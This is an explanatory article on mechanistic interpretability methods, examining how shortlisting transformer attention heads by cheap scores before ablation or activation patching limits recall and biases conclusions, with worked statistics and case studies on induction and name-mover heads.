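# How the choice of candidate components biases what interpretability research finds

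## What is a candidate filter, and why do researchers use one?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains a neural network's behaviour in terms of its internal computations. A typical study picks one behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name, and looks for the parts of the network that produce it. Researchers can test directly whether a part matters by changing it while the network runs and measuring what happens to the output. Large networks have far too many parts to test each one this way, so many studies first rank the parts by a score that takes less computation, then test only those near the top. This score is a candidate filter, and the parts that pass it form the shortlist.

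### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all of this work concerns transformers, the networks behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. At every token position it keeps a long vector of numbers, called the residual stream. Each layer contains an attention module and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which both take the vector as input and add their output to it. The vector at any depth is therefore the token's initial encoding plus everything that earlier modules have added. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that this sum allows researchers to split a model's computation into contributions from separate parts.

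An attention module consists of several attention heads, which move information between positions. Each head does two separate calculations. The attention pattern determines where the head reads from by assigning each position a set of weights that add up to one across the positions available to it. The value and output weights determine which information from those positions the head writes to the residual stream, and in what form. So a head can put nearly all its attention on one word and still write nothing that affects the answer.

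The MLP works on one position at a time. It expands the residual vector into a much longer list of numbers, passes each number through a nonlinear function, and projects the result back. Each entry in that longer list is a neuron. Neurons and heads are convenient units because they are built into the architecture, but they often respond to several unrelated things. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reviews this problem at length. One response is to train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites an activation vector as a combination of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each direction is an SAE feature, and researchers often treat it as a unit of meaning.

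A component is a part of a model that a researcher can intervene on separately, such as a head, neuron, layer or SAE feature. A circuit is a set of components and connections that together carry out a behaviour.

### Ablation and activation patching

The oldest causal test is ablation, which removes a component's output and checks whether the behaviour gets worse. Some researchers replace the output with zeros, and others use its average over a dataset. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) repeats an objection from earlier work that both replacements can push the model into states that no real input would produce.

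Activation patching avoids this by borrowing the replacement value from another real prompt. A pair of prompts from Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, shows how it works. The clean prompt reads "City: Barcelona, Country:" and the model should continue with "Spain". The other prompt, the source of noise, has the same form but names Beijing, so the continuation is "China". The researcher runs the model on both prompts and stores the activations. Then comes a third run, again on the Barcelona prompt. When the computation reaches the chosen component, its activation gives way to the stored value from the Beijing run, and everything downstream recomputes as usual. The effect of the component *n* is the change in some measure *L* of the behaviour, here the negative log probability of "Spain":

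effect(*n*) = *L*(Barcelona run with *n* set to its Beijing value) − *L*(ordinary Barcelona run)

If the effect is large, the component carried information about Barcelona that the answer depended on. Kramár's team averages the effect over a set of prompt pairs and takes the absolute value as the component's contribution. This measure depends on which prompts are paired. Here both prompts ask for a country in the same format, so a component that only tracks the format has nearly the same activation in both runs. Patching it changes little, even if the model could not answer without it.

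Patching in this direction, from the corrupted prompt into the clean one, is called noising. Denoising goes the other way. The model runs on the Beijing prompt with one activation replaced by its value from the Barcelona run, and the researcher checks whether "Spain" comes back. Noising tests whether a component is necessary for the behaviour, and denoising tests whether it is sufficient to restore it. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) stresses that the two tests are not symmetric. Suppose the answer depends on two heads working together. Noising either head breaks the behaviour, but denoising only one restores nothing, because the other head still has its activation from the Beijing prompt. If either head could instead do the job alone, noising one would have no visible effect, while denoising one could be enough to bring "Spain" back. A researcher who runs only one of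 the tests could draw opposite conclusions about the same head in these two cases.

Patching lets every later component react to the change, so it measures the total effect, which includes every route from the component to the output. The direct effect counts only the route along the residual stream that doesn't pass through later components. For example, the model's prediction comes from the last position in the prompt, so a neuron active at the word "Barcelona" has a direct effect of zero. It can affect the prediction only through an attention head that moves its contribution to the last position. Direct effects are easy to compute for all components at once because the residual stream is a sum. This makes them a natural choice for a quick score, but they miss components that only prepare material for others.

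### Why not test everything?

Every patch needs its own forward pass, a complete run of the model. Chinchilla 70B, a language model with 70 billion parameters, has roughly 2.6 million neurons. Kramár and colleagues count each neuron once per token position, which gives 2.7 billion neuron nodes for a prompt of 1,024 tokens. At ten forward passes a second, patching every node would take more than eight years for a single pair of prompts. Researchers usually want an average over many pairs. One of the smaller test sets in the same work, built from six names, has 120 pairs.

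The computation needed to test every component depends heavily on the size of the components. Whole layers number in the dozens and attention heads in the hundreds or low thousands, so with short prompts a researcher can patch them all. Kramár and colleagues say their shortcut offers no benefit in that case. An SAE dictionary usually contains many more features than the layer has neurons, but few of them are active at any one token, and a feature that stays inactive throughout a run mostly doesn't need testing.

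To reduce the computation, researchers usually calculate a quick score for every component, sort the components by that score, and run the causal test down the list until they run out of compute or decide to stop. Kramár's team calls the scoring step prefiltering and the causal step verification. Their filter is attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate every component's patching effect at once. It needs two forward passes and one backward pass for each pair of prompts, however many components there are. This takes much less compute than testing every component, but the approximation fails for some of them.

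### Two recent pipelines

Two studies from the autumn of 2026 show the procedure on attention heads. Erramilli (2026), in *ObserverBench*, a benchmark for estimates that guide interventions on models, needed a set of heads that matter for copying. Each prompt lists pairs such as "A red, B blue, C green" and later repeats one key. If the key is B, the test is whether the model, Qwen2.5-7B, prefers "blue" to the other two colours. Erramilli ranked the model's 784 heads by how strongly they attend to the correct value relative to the other values, then ablated only the top 32, one at a time, by replacing each head's output with an average. He kept eight of these, with at most two from any layer.

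The eight heads do matter. On 256 fresh prompts, ablating them together lowered the model's preference for the right answer by 3.45 logits (the raw scores from which a model computes its probabilities). Ablating eight low-scoring control heads from the same layers lowered it by 0.17. Erramilli bases his case for the panel on this result, not on the attention scores. But the comparison covers only the chosen heads and the controls. It doesn't measure the individual effects of the 752 heads below the cut, and he does not claim to have found the complete circuit.

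Limited compute alone hardly explains such a strict filter. A later stage of the same study measured all 256 combinations of the eight heads, half of them on 256 prompts and half on 512, for a total of about 98,000 measurements. Ablating each of the 752 remaining heads on 128 prompts would have taken about 96,000. The filter is sensible for a benchmark that only needs some heads with solid effects, but a study of how the model copies would have had good reason to include the extra runs.

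Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, use a less strict filter. Their prompts contain different numbers of the symbols B and C, and they look for the heads through which these counts shift the model's preference between two answer words. Their main model, Pythia-410M, has 384 heads. For each head, they compute how far the vector it writes at the final position pushes the output towards one answer over the other. The filter score is the change in that push between prompts with many Bs and prompts with few. This method, direct logit attribution, estimates each head's direct effect on the output.

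The top 192 heads, half of the total, went on to single-head interventions. A search over the best 48 of those then built up a set of at most 12 heads, scoring each set jointly by ablation and by patching in both directions. Ablating the final sets removed 65.5 to 91.6 per cent of the count effect, depending on the order of the symbols. Ablating random heads from the same layers removed 2 to 7 per cent.

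The paper also compares the filter with the causal test. Across 500 sampled sets of heads for each ordering, the summed filter scores correlated at 0.84 to 0.92 with the effect of ablation. This is good evidence that the score is informative overall, but a single head could still have a low score and a large effect. A theorem in the paper gives conditions under which a finite sample of prompts recovers the "correct" shortlist, meaning the one the same score would yield with unlimited prompts. The theorem does not guarantee that this shortlist includes the heads with the largest causal effects.

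The weakest result, 65.5 per cent, came from the ordering that places all the Cs before the Bs. There the search used all 12 heads it was allowed and was still improving when it stopped. That limit may well explain much of the missing third. MLPs, which the search did not cover, might also explain it, as might some of the 192 heads that were never intervened on. The published numbers are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

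### The filters in use

Attention and direct logit attribution are two of a larger family of scores. The table lists the common ones with the work each requires.

| Filter | What the score measures | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | How much of a head's attention falls on a token that the researcher considers relevant | Forward passes |
| Activation size or selectivity | How strongly a unit responds, or how much more strongly it responds to one kind of input than to others | Forward passes |
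| Probe accuracy | How well a small trained classifier (a probe) can read a property from a component's activations | Labelled examples and training of the probe |
| Direct logit attribution | How far a component's output pushes one answer over another by the direct route | Forward passes |
| Attribution patching | A gradient-based estimate of the effect that activation patching would find | Two forward passes and one backward pass per prompt pair |
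| Fisher information | How sensitive the model's predictions are to small changes in a component's weights | Backward passes |

None of these scores involves an intervention. Each rests on the assumption that important components have a particular property, such as attending to the relevant word, responding strongly, or having a large effect on the output when their activation changes slightly.

Automated research now uses filters of this kind too. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of AI agents that generates hypotheses about a model's internals and runs experiments to test them. The agents draw on a library of 32 methods in eleven families, which include magnitude rankings, probes, gradient scores and projections onto the vocabulary. Wang, Fang and colleagues note that exact interventions can take a lot of compute, so researchers often narrow the candidates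 first with magnitude or gradient screens. They also note that a large magnitude does not show that a component is necessary, and that gradient rankings can miss effects that later computation cancels or amplifies.

In one case study, the system looked for the heads that let Pythia-1B report what another person believes. It ranked the heads by Fisher information and ablated the top ones. Zeroing the highest-ranked head cut accuracy on the task from 0.86 to 0.34, while ablating random heads changed little. The filter therefore found a head that matters, and the random ablations suggest that most heads do not. They don't rule out a lower-ranked head that matters as much, because a few random draws are unlikely to include a rare one.

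The causal test can correct only one of the two kinds of mistake a filter makes, as Kramár and colleagues point out when explaining how they compare methods. A false positive, a component that scores well but does nothing, is a minor nuisance because the test exposes it and the researcher can remove it. A false negative, a component that matters but scores badly, never gets tested. Erramilli's study measured the individual effects of 32 heads, so it would have revealed an idle head among them but missed an important head at rank 300. The experiment can measure the shortlist's precision (the share of its components that are causally important) but not its recall (the share of important components that it contains). Finding missed components requires testing ones the filter rejected, and testing all of them is the work the filter was meant to avoid.

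## How does a filter change what a study can conclude?

A study that tests only the components on its shortlist can miss many that matter. Suppose a model has 1,000 attention heads, and 40 of them matter for some behaviour. If the filter shortlists 50 heads and causal tests show that 20 of those matter, the study has missed the other 20 heads that matter.

| | Matters | Does not matter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
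| Shortlisted | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Rejected | 20 | 930 | 950 |
| All heads | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

The researcher knows every number in the top row but only the totals of the other two. Precision, which needs only the top row, is 20 of 50, or 40 per cent. Recall is 20 of 40, or 50 per cent, but the researcher can't calculate it. The top row would look the same if the model had only 20 important heads (a recall of 100 per cent) or 220 (9 per cent). Testing the shortlist on more prompts makes the top row more accurate but doesn't narrow this range.

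Even if ablating all 50 shortlisted heads destroys the behaviour, the other 950 may still include important ones. Heads often work in sequence, and removing one stage is enough to destroy the behaviour, so the result could be the same even if the filter had rejected every head of an earlier stage.

The numbers also depend on the threshold the researcher chooses. Effects vary in size, so a head "matters" if its effect is above that threshold, and a lower threshold would add heads to both rows. Recall counts every important head equally, so the 20 missed heads could all have small effects, or one of them could have the largest effect in the model.

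### Estimating recall from a sample of rejects

The obvious remedy is to test some of the rejected heads, chosen at random. Say the researcher tests 95 of them, a tenth of the total. On average this sample will contain 2 of the 20 missed heads, which scales up to the right answer:

estimated missed heads = 950 × 2/95 = 20

estimated recall = 20 / (20 + 20) = 50%

However, an estimate from a single sample can be far off. Only about 29 per cent of samples contain exactly two important heads. Even with that result, a researcher can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that the filter missed between 3 and 67 heads, which puts its recall between 23 and 87 per cent.

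About one sample in eight contains no important heads, and the formula then gives a recall of 100 per cent. Accepting that figure would be a serious mistake. When none of *n* randomly sampled items has some property, a rule of thumb puts the 95 per cent upper limit on its frequency at 3/*n*. Here the limit is 3/95 of the 950 rejected heads, so the filter could have missed about 30 important heads (an exact calculation gives 28), and recall could be as low as 40 per cent. A handful of random controls is even weaker evidence, because eight heads drawn from these rejects would include no important one about 84 per cent of the time.

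Medical researchers have dealt with the same problem for decades. Patients often take a quick test first, and mostly those who test positive then get a definitive one, such as a biopsy. De Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues (2011) call the result partial verification bias in *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*. If the quick test alone determines who gets the biopsy, the data give an unbiased estimate of precision, the share of positives who are ill, but a biased estimate of sensitivity, the medical term for recall. If doctors also refer patients for other reasons, both estimates can be biased. Interpretability researchers do something similar when they add a few heads known from earlier papers to the shortlist.

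The calculation above is a simple case of a correction Begg and Greenes published in 1983, which applies the rate of disease among verified patients to unverified patients with the same test result. As de Groot and colleagues explain, this works only if the choice of whom to verify is effectively random among patients with the same result. Doctors can rarely arrange that, since they have good reasons for sending some patients to biopsy and sparing others, but researchers can easily do it with attention heads.

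The harder problem is that a good filter leaves few misses to find. Cronin and Vickers show this with a hypothetical cancer screening programme in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (2008). Of 400 patients with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy anyway, and 5 of those have cancer. The scan's sensitivity is 91 per cent when calculated only from patients with biopsies, and 57 per cent after correction. If only one of the 40 had cancer, the corrected figure would be 87 per cent, and if none did, it would be 100 per cent.

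Cronin and Vickers discuss a study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100 per cent because it found no missed cases. They calculate that a single missed case would have reduced this to 70 per cent. In a much larger study of heart disease, which found 32 missed cases, finding seven or eight more or fewer would have changed the estimate by only about three percentage points. Researchers who estimate recall from a sample of rejected components should therefore also report how many misses they found, because even a sample of several hundred heads is not very informative if it contains only one miss.

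### Survivors that resemble each other by construction

Even components that pass the filter and prove to matter can mislead, because they are not a random sample of the important ones. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) describes a typical procedure. Researchers score each attention head by how much more strongly it attends to a target position, such as a particular name, than to other positions. Heads that score above a fixed threshold form a candidate circuit, usually of 3 to 13 heads, which researchers then ablate as a group.

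Every head in such a circuit attends strongly to the target, because the filter selected for that. A researcher who ablates the group and sees a large effect has learned that heads with this attention pattern matter, but can't conclude that all the heads responsible for the task attend to the target, because the filter excluded heads that contribute in other ways. If the filter is direct logit attribution, which Li, Khargonekar and Shen used, the circuit will tend to look like a set of heads that write the answer, with few earlier heads that prepare for it.

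When the selected components share a property, that is better evidence of a real pattern if the filter ignored the property than if it selected for it. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) ranks attention heads by causal effect, without using attention weights, and applies activation patching to the top 50. If these heads attend to the same kind of word, the ranking did not guarantee that they would.

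The same study checks its result with a second search, which suppresses a growing group of heads together. This can reveal the importance of heads that a one-at-a-time screen undervalues because another head does the same job. But the second search chooses only among the 30 heads with the highest ablation scores, so it doesn't test the rest. A head whose backup compensates for it almost fully would have a low score and would probably be left out.

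Selection can also distort relationships between properties, a problem the economist James Heckman analysed in 1979. Wages, for example, are observed only for people who have jobs. People with little schooling who do have a job may have other advantages that raise their pay, so a comparison among workers can understate how much schooling raises pay. Heckman's correction estimates each person's chance of being in the sample and adds a term based on that estimate to the wage equation.

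Something similar could happen with heads. Suppose a filter favours late layers, and a researcher uses its shortlist to test whether late heads have larger effects than early ones. An early head must be exceptional in some way to pass, and whatever makes it exceptional may also give it a large effect. The early heads on the shortlist are then stronger than early heads in general, so the difference between early and late layers looks too small. Economists need a statistical model to correct for this kind of selection because they cannot observe what a person without a job would have earned, but an interpretability researcher can test more early heads.

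### Selecting and measuring on the same prompts

Filters can also make effects look too large. A measured effect is the true effect plus some noise from the particular prompts, so choosing the largest measurements favours components whose noise happened to be positive. If 1,000 heads have no true effect and the noise in each measurement has a standard deviation of 0.1 logits, the largest measurement will be about 0.32 logits on average, even though the same head would average zero on fresh prompts.

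How much selection inflates a reported effect depends on how closely the selection score is related to that effect. If a researcher selects heads by attention and then reports the ablation effects of all of them, the inflation is probably small, because the same quirks of the prompts would have to raise both the attention scores and the ablation effects. A gradient score is riskier because it estimates the effect that the researcher will report. The inflation is worst when a study runs the causal test on the whole shortlist, keeps the few components with the largest effects, and reports those same measurements.

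Neuroscientists call this circular analysis, or double dipping. In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (2009), Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues checked all 134 brain-imaging papers that five leading journals published in 2008. They found at least one circular analysis in 57 of them, or 42 per cent. They did not think that the main claims of all 57 were wrong, because the distortion may often be small.

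The bias can also be very large. In one demonstration, volunteers in a scanner looked at pictures of objects while doing one of two tasks. The researchers used all the scans to choose which brain locations to analyse, and only then divided the scans into a training half and a test half. They then tried to identify the type of object and the task from brain activity. Accuracy was above 90 per cent for both, but they got equivalent results when they replaced the scans with random numbers. Once they made the choice of locations independent of the test data, accuracy fell to chance for the task and to about 75 per cent for the type of object, which was still significant. The circular analysis could not show that only the object finding was real.

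The researchers in this demonstration had a test set, but it failed because they had already used it for selection. In interpretability, held-out prompts likewise have to stay out of both the filter step and any later choice among the shortlisted components.

Statisticians have long known about this. *Inference conditional on selection* (2026), a review of methods for drawing valid conclusions after such a choice, quotes a 1949 warning by Koopmans and notes that the practice is still common in several sciences. Researchers agree less about how much harm it does. In *Everything you never wanted to know about circular analysis*, by Kriegeskorte, Lindquist and colleagues, five researchers with different views answer the same questions. Thomas Nichols points out that the bias shrinks towards zero as the true effect grows relative to the noise. Edward Vul replies that nobody can tell how inflated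 a circular estimate is without redoing the analysis properly.

Some evidence from attention heads suggests that the inflation can be small. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, ablated each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small on a copying task. The prompt lists four words and then repeats the first three, and the model should supply the fourth. Huang used 100 prompts to choose the five heads with the largest effects and another 100 to measure those effects. The ranking of all 144 heads was nearly the same on both sets (correlation 0.974). On the second set, ablating one of the five heads lowered the log probability of the correct word by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.051 for random heads from the same layers. Because the rankings were so stable, measuring the effects on the selection prompts would probably have given similar results.

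Huang's study also needed no filter, so it tested every head. All its experiments on GPT-2 small took less than four minutes on a computer without a graphics processor.

Both of Huang's sets of prompts have the same format, so the fresh set protects against the quirks of individual prompts but not those of the format. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) goes further by using separate prompts to find candidate heads, rank them and measure their effects. It fixes the final set of heads before measuring the effects. To calculate uncertainty, it resamples whole sentence templates before resampling the prompts within them, so that a hundred variations on one sentence don't count as a hundred independent pieces of evidence.

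How researchers choose a layer to intervene on also affects what they can conclude. If they choose the layer with the largest measured effect, that measurement is probably inflated, so they need to measure the effect again on fresh prompts. Choosing the layer with a probe avoids most of this inflation, but they may end up with a layer whose information the model doesn't use.

### What should a study disclose?

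Readers can allow for these distortions only if they know what a study assumed. Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Position* that interpretability papers that make causal claims should state their identification assumptions, the conditions under which those claims follow from the experiments. They borrow the idea from econometrics, where authors routinely state such conditions and critics know which ones to challenge.

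Lin and Liu want the abstract to make clear whether the paper claims causation or only association and, if causation, to name the strategy that supports the claim. They also want the main text to have a numbered section of assumptions, with reasons and evidence for each. For each core assumption, researchers should provide a test, an analysis of what happens if it is false, or a description of the finding that would count against it. They should also discuss how their conclusions would change if the key assumptions failed.

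Lin and Liu list circuit completeness as an assumption of activation patching, meaning that the targeted components account for all the causal pathways. Any study that uses a filter and then presents its shortlist as the mechanism relies on this assumption. Under Lin and Liu's proposal, the researcher with 1,000 heads would have to state that the 950 rejected heads contain nothing important and give a reason to believe it. Having to do this would probably make the researcher want to test a few of the rejected heads.

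Lin and Liu support their case with an audit of ten well-known papers. None had a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed them in part. A single coder read the main texts, and the sample was hand-picked, so the audit shows that prominent papers omit such a section but not how common the omission is. A larger audit of 30 papers also found no such section, but this adds little because its coders read only titles, abstracts and basic publication details, and could hardly have found a section in the main text that way. Their proposal doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

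### Which claims need only precision?

But many causal claims don't require a complete circuit, and this is the best defence of filters. If ablating a head makes a model worse at copying, then the head contributes to copying, whatever the untested heads do. A study that claims only that certain components matter needs precision, which its causal tests measure directly. Kramár and colleagues defend their shortcut partly on these grounds, since researchers usually care about a small set of components with large effects.

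The defence covers some common claims and leaves out others:

| Claim | Could an untested component overturn it? |
|---|---|
| These heads contribute to the behaviour | No |
| At least one head of this kind exists | No |
| These are the most important heads | Yes, if it has a larger effect |
| Only a few heads are involved | Yes, if there are many more like it |
| The heads that do this job attend to the name | Yes, if it does the job while attending elsewhere |
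| No head does this | Yes, a single example is enough |
| This is how the model does it | Yes, if it supplies a missing step or another route |

Kramár and colleagues mention an interest in finding a few large effects, which belongs in the third row. A filter used for this purpose can miss small contributors, but it still needs high recall for large ones. Kramár and colleagues accept this, and they offer a diagnostic that uses random subsets to put an upper bound on the effect any missed component could have.

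Even the claim in the top row can be weaker than it sounds. Vul argues that almost any brain region would show some involvement in almost any task if researchers measured it precisely enough, so it is more useful to ask how involved a region is. The same is probably true of attention heads, so an effect's size, and how it compares with the effects of other heads, is more informative than the fact that it isn't zero.

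A component may also count as "contributing" to a task because intervening on it causes damage that has little to do with that task. Huang tested whether the five copying heads mattered more for copying than for arithmetic. They did, by 0.139 in log probability, but random sets of five heads showed at least as large a difference in about 8 per cent of draws. In a repeat with 500 prompts per task, the difference fell to 0.056, and random sets matched it in 27 per cent of draws. All five heads would count as correct picks if the standard is a drop in copying performance, but the evidence that their role is specific to copying is weak.

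## Do attention patterns pick out the heads that matter?

Attention patterns take little work to compute and seem easy to interpret. If, at the end of a prompt, a head puts most of its attention on the right answer, it is a natural candidate for helping to produce that answer. Choosing heads this way usually works for the well-studied behaviour of continuing a repeated sequence, though it can miss a head with a large effect. It is much less reliable on other tasks.

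### The induction score and the selectivity ratio

Suppose a model reads these five tokens:

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | (start) | lamp | river | seven | lamp |

"Lamp" has appeared before, and "river" came after it, so a model that continues repeated sequences should predict "river". An induction head does this by attending from the second "lamp" to the token after the first one, and copying what it finds there. Its induction score is the average attention it gives to that token:

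induction score(*h*) = average over prompts of *A*ₕ(*q*, *p* + 1)

Here *A*ₕ(*q*, *j*) is the attention weight of head *h* from position *q* to position *j*, *q* is the position of the repeated token, and *p* is the position where it first appeared. In the example *q* is 4 and *p* is 1, so the score uses the attention on position 2. Researchers usually build the prompts from random tokens so the model can't guess the continuation from general knowledge.

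Raw attention is hard to compare across prompts of different lengths, because 10 per cent is a lot for one token among a thousand and very little for one among five. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, therefore divides it by the share that a head would give each position if it spread its attention evenly:

selectivity = (attention on the target positions) / (1 / (*T* − *k*))

*T* is the number of tokens and *k* the number of target positions. A head that puts 80 per cent of its attention on "river" has a selectivity of 0.8 × 4 = 3.2. The same 80 per cent gives a selectivity of 204 in Xu's 256-token sequences.

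Xu scores every head on six attention patterns. In the induction pattern, the second "lamp" attends to "river". In the others, it attends to the previous token ("seven"), the duplicate token (the first "lamp"), the first token in the prompt, the current token, or a few positions just before the current one. Xu counts a head as part of the induction circuit if its induction selectivity is at least 50.

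In a 256-token sequence, a head can reach that selectivity with only about 20 per cent of its attention on the target. Xu reports a selectivity of 98 million for one previous-token head, but the formula as printed has a maximum of 255 for these sequences, so the largest published values can't come from it. They are possible if the denominator is the head's measured average attention to all other positions, which is close to zero when the head attends almost entirely to one position. Increasing attention to the target from 99 to 99.9 per cent would then multiply the selectivity by about ten, so differences between very large scores mean little.

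### What a pattern leaves out

The output of a head at position *q* is a weighted sum over the positions it can read:

output(*q*) = Σⱼ *A*(*q*, *j*) · *W* *x*ⱼ

The vector *x*ⱼ is the content at position *j*, and the matrix *W* combines the head's value and output weights. Both scores use only *A*, so a head that promotes the word it attends to can get the same score as one that suppresses that word or writes nothing useful. Some heads in the best-known circuit in GPT-2 small do suppress the word they attend to.

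An attention pattern also shows only one step of a longer computation. For the second "lamp" to attend to "river", an earlier head must have marked "river" as the token that follows "lamp". Previous-token heads can do this by copying each token to the next position. The induction head then attends to the position marked "lamp". A researcher who filters by induction score will find the induction head and miss the previous-token head, although the behaviour depends on both.

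Xu tested this in three models that use about a billion parameters for each token. Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B are ordinary transformers trained on different data, and OLMoE 1B-7B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many MLPs. Zeroing eight or nine previous-token heads reduced accuracy on repeated sequences to 0.3 per cent or less in all three. In Pythia, none of these heads was also an induction head. The result is less clear in OLMoE, where removing the previous-token heads lowered accuracy by 4.5 percentage points and removing random heads from the induction heads' layers lowered it by 3.5.

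Many heads, called attention sinks, also attend mostly to the first token of the prompt, whatever that token is. Xu estimates that they make up 54 to 58 per cent of heads in Pythia 1B and about 80 per cent in OLMo 1B. Labelling each head by its strongest pattern can therefore hide a second role. In Pythia 410M, head L11H14 (layer 11, head 14) has a selectivity of 287 for the first token and 124 for induction, and ablating it alone halves accuracy on repeated sequences. Xu's solution is to screen every head for the pattern of interest, even if another pattern is stronger.

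### One task in three models

*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, also by Xu, applies the same approach to a task with more steps. In "When Anna and Mark went to the park, Mark gave a book to", the next word should be "Anna", the indirect object. All three models give the right name a higher probability than the wrong one on more than 99 per cent of these prompts.

Earlier work on GPT-2 small suggests two kinds of head to look for at the last position. Name-movers attend to "Anna" and copy it. S-inhibition heads attend to the subject, "Mark", and help to suppress it. Xu scores them with two ratios:

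name-mover selectivity = attention to "Anna" / attention to "Mark"

S-inhibition selectivity = attention to "Mark" / attention to "Anna"

"Mark" appears twice, so both ratios use whichever occurrence gets more attention. An S-inhibition head must also give "Mark" at least 10 per cent of its attention. The published definition sets no such minimum for name-movers, so a head could score 20 by giving "Anna" 2 per cent and "Mark" 0.1 per cent.

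Xu then ablated the top five heads of each kind by replacing their outputs with averages, and did the same for ten random sets of five heads from the same layers. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points. The last column is the difference between the two results divided by the standard deviation across the random sets.

| Heads ablated | Model | Top five | Random sets (mean ± SD) | Difference in SDs |
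|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name-movers | Pythia 1B | +7 | +2.7 ± 4.0 | +1.1 |
| Name-movers | OLMo 1B | −17 | −9.6 ± 8.8 | −0.8 |
| Name-movers | OLMoE 1B-7B | −18 | −0.5 ± 5.1 | −3.4 |
| S-inhibition | Pythia 1B | −33 | −4.4 ± 7.3 | −3.9 |
| S-inhibition | OLMo 1B | −32 | −6.6 ± 9.3 | −2.7 |
| S-inhibition | OLMoE 1B-7B | +1 | −10.6 ± 13.5 | +0.9 |

Removing Pythia's name-movers raised accuracy by 7 points, but removing random heads also raised it slightly, and the difference between the two effects is only about one standard deviation. So the name-movers don't seem to be needed, but there is little evidence that they lower accuracy. It is surprising that they seem unnecessary, because Pythia has by far the sharpest name-mover of the three models. Its best head attends about 20 times as strongly to the right name as to the wrong one, compared with about 8 times in OLMoE and 4 times in OLMo.

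Xu compares groups by dividing the effect of the chosen heads by the average effect of the random ones. This gives 34 for OLMoE's name-movers and 7.4 for Pythia's S-inhibition heads. But the 34 is high mainly because the random average happens to be close to zero. Measured in standard deviations, Pythia's result is slightly stronger.

The largest effect came from ablating previous-token heads in Pythia, which neither ratio is designed to find. Accuracy fell by 82 points, from 90 per cent to about 8. Ablating previous-token heads instead raised accuracy by 6 points in OLMo and by 26 in OLMoE. The group that matters most therefore differs between models: previous-token heads in Pythia, S-inhibition heads in OLMo and name-movers in OLMoE. The comparison with ten random sets doesn't cover the 82-point drop, but the drop is unlikely to reflect general damage, because ablating the same heads did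 not reduce Pythia's performance on a task about the order of years. A researcher who applied the name-mover filter from GPT-2 to Pythia would have tested five heads with the right pattern, found that ablating them did no harm, and never tested the previous-token heads.

Xu calls Pythia's name-movers "correlates" of the behaviour, which may understate their role. Accuracy fell by 53 points when Xu ablated them together with the S-inhibition heads, compared with 33 when Xu ablated the S-inhibition heads alone, and the model began to rank the wrong name above the right one. The name-movers therefore seem to contribute when the S-inhibition heads are missing, although this larger ablation has no ten-set comparison either.

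The choice of measure can also hide an effect. Ablating OLMoE's S-inhibition heads left accuracy unchanged but reduced the average lead of the right name over the wrong one from 3.95 logits to 0.95. Someone who looked only at accuracy would have dismissed these heads, even though the filter had found them.

### How often does the filter succeed?

Xu ran the same ten-set comparison on two more tasks: producing a year later than a given year, and producing the next item in a sequence such as the days of the week. Together with the naming task, this gave twelve groups of heads selected by their attention patterns. For six of them, ablating the group did more harm than ablating the random sets by at least two standard deviations, although in one of the six the loss was only about one point. If the patterns were irrelevant, almost none of the twelve groups should pass this test. The filter is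 therefore much better than a random choice, but only about half the groups it picked stood out.

The clearest success is Pythia on the year task, where ablating the five heads that attend most selectively to the starting year lowered performance by 69 points and ablating random heads did not lower it. But a large effect can mislead. In OLMo on the sequence task, ablating the selected heads lowered performance by 81 points, but all five are in the first layer, and ablating five random heads from that layer lowered it by 57.5 points on average.

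On a fourth task, the filter selected heads that lowered the model's accuracy. The model is given the cities where two people live and has to complete a sentence about one of them, as in "Anna lives in Paris. Mark lives in Rome. Anna lives in". Xu selected the five heads in Pythia that attended most selectively to the right city. Ablating them raised accuracy from 49 to 86 per cent, and each was harmful on its own. Four of them were mainly attention sinks. They also gave the right city only 1.2 to 1.4 times as much attention as the wrong one, so the pattern was weak.

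Excluding attention sinks fixed the problem in Pythia, where ablating the new top five heads lowered performance by 16 points. In OLMo, all five original candidates were attention sinks, so the same rule removed them even though three contributed to the task. Their replacements had almost no effect. Xu concludes that researchers should ablate each candidate individually, though this only helps with heads already on the shortlist.

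Xu's single-author study covers three models with one training run each, and another run could produce a different leading group of heads. When Xu trained a much smaller model six times on the same data, different heads learned to do the same retrieval task each time.

### An important head that the induction screen excludes

OLMoE seemed to have a complete induction circuit. Four heads passed the threshold of 50, and zeroing them reduced accuracy on repeated sequences from 4.8 per cent to zero. When checking whether 50 was a sensible threshold, Xu counted this as capturing 100 per cent of the effect.

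But a fifth head also matters. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, examined L3H15, which attends from the current token to its earlier occurrence (in the example, from the second "lamp" to the first). Its induction selectivity never rose above 1 during training, so it never came close to passing. Zeroing it lowered accuracy by 3.2 points, while zeroing random heads from the same layer lowered it by 0.48 points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.48. The accuracy test has 2,000 sequences, so zeroing L3H15 lost the model about 64 of its roughly 96 correct answers.

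So removing the four selected heads destroyed the behaviour, even though the filter had excluded a head on which two-thirds of the accuracy depended.

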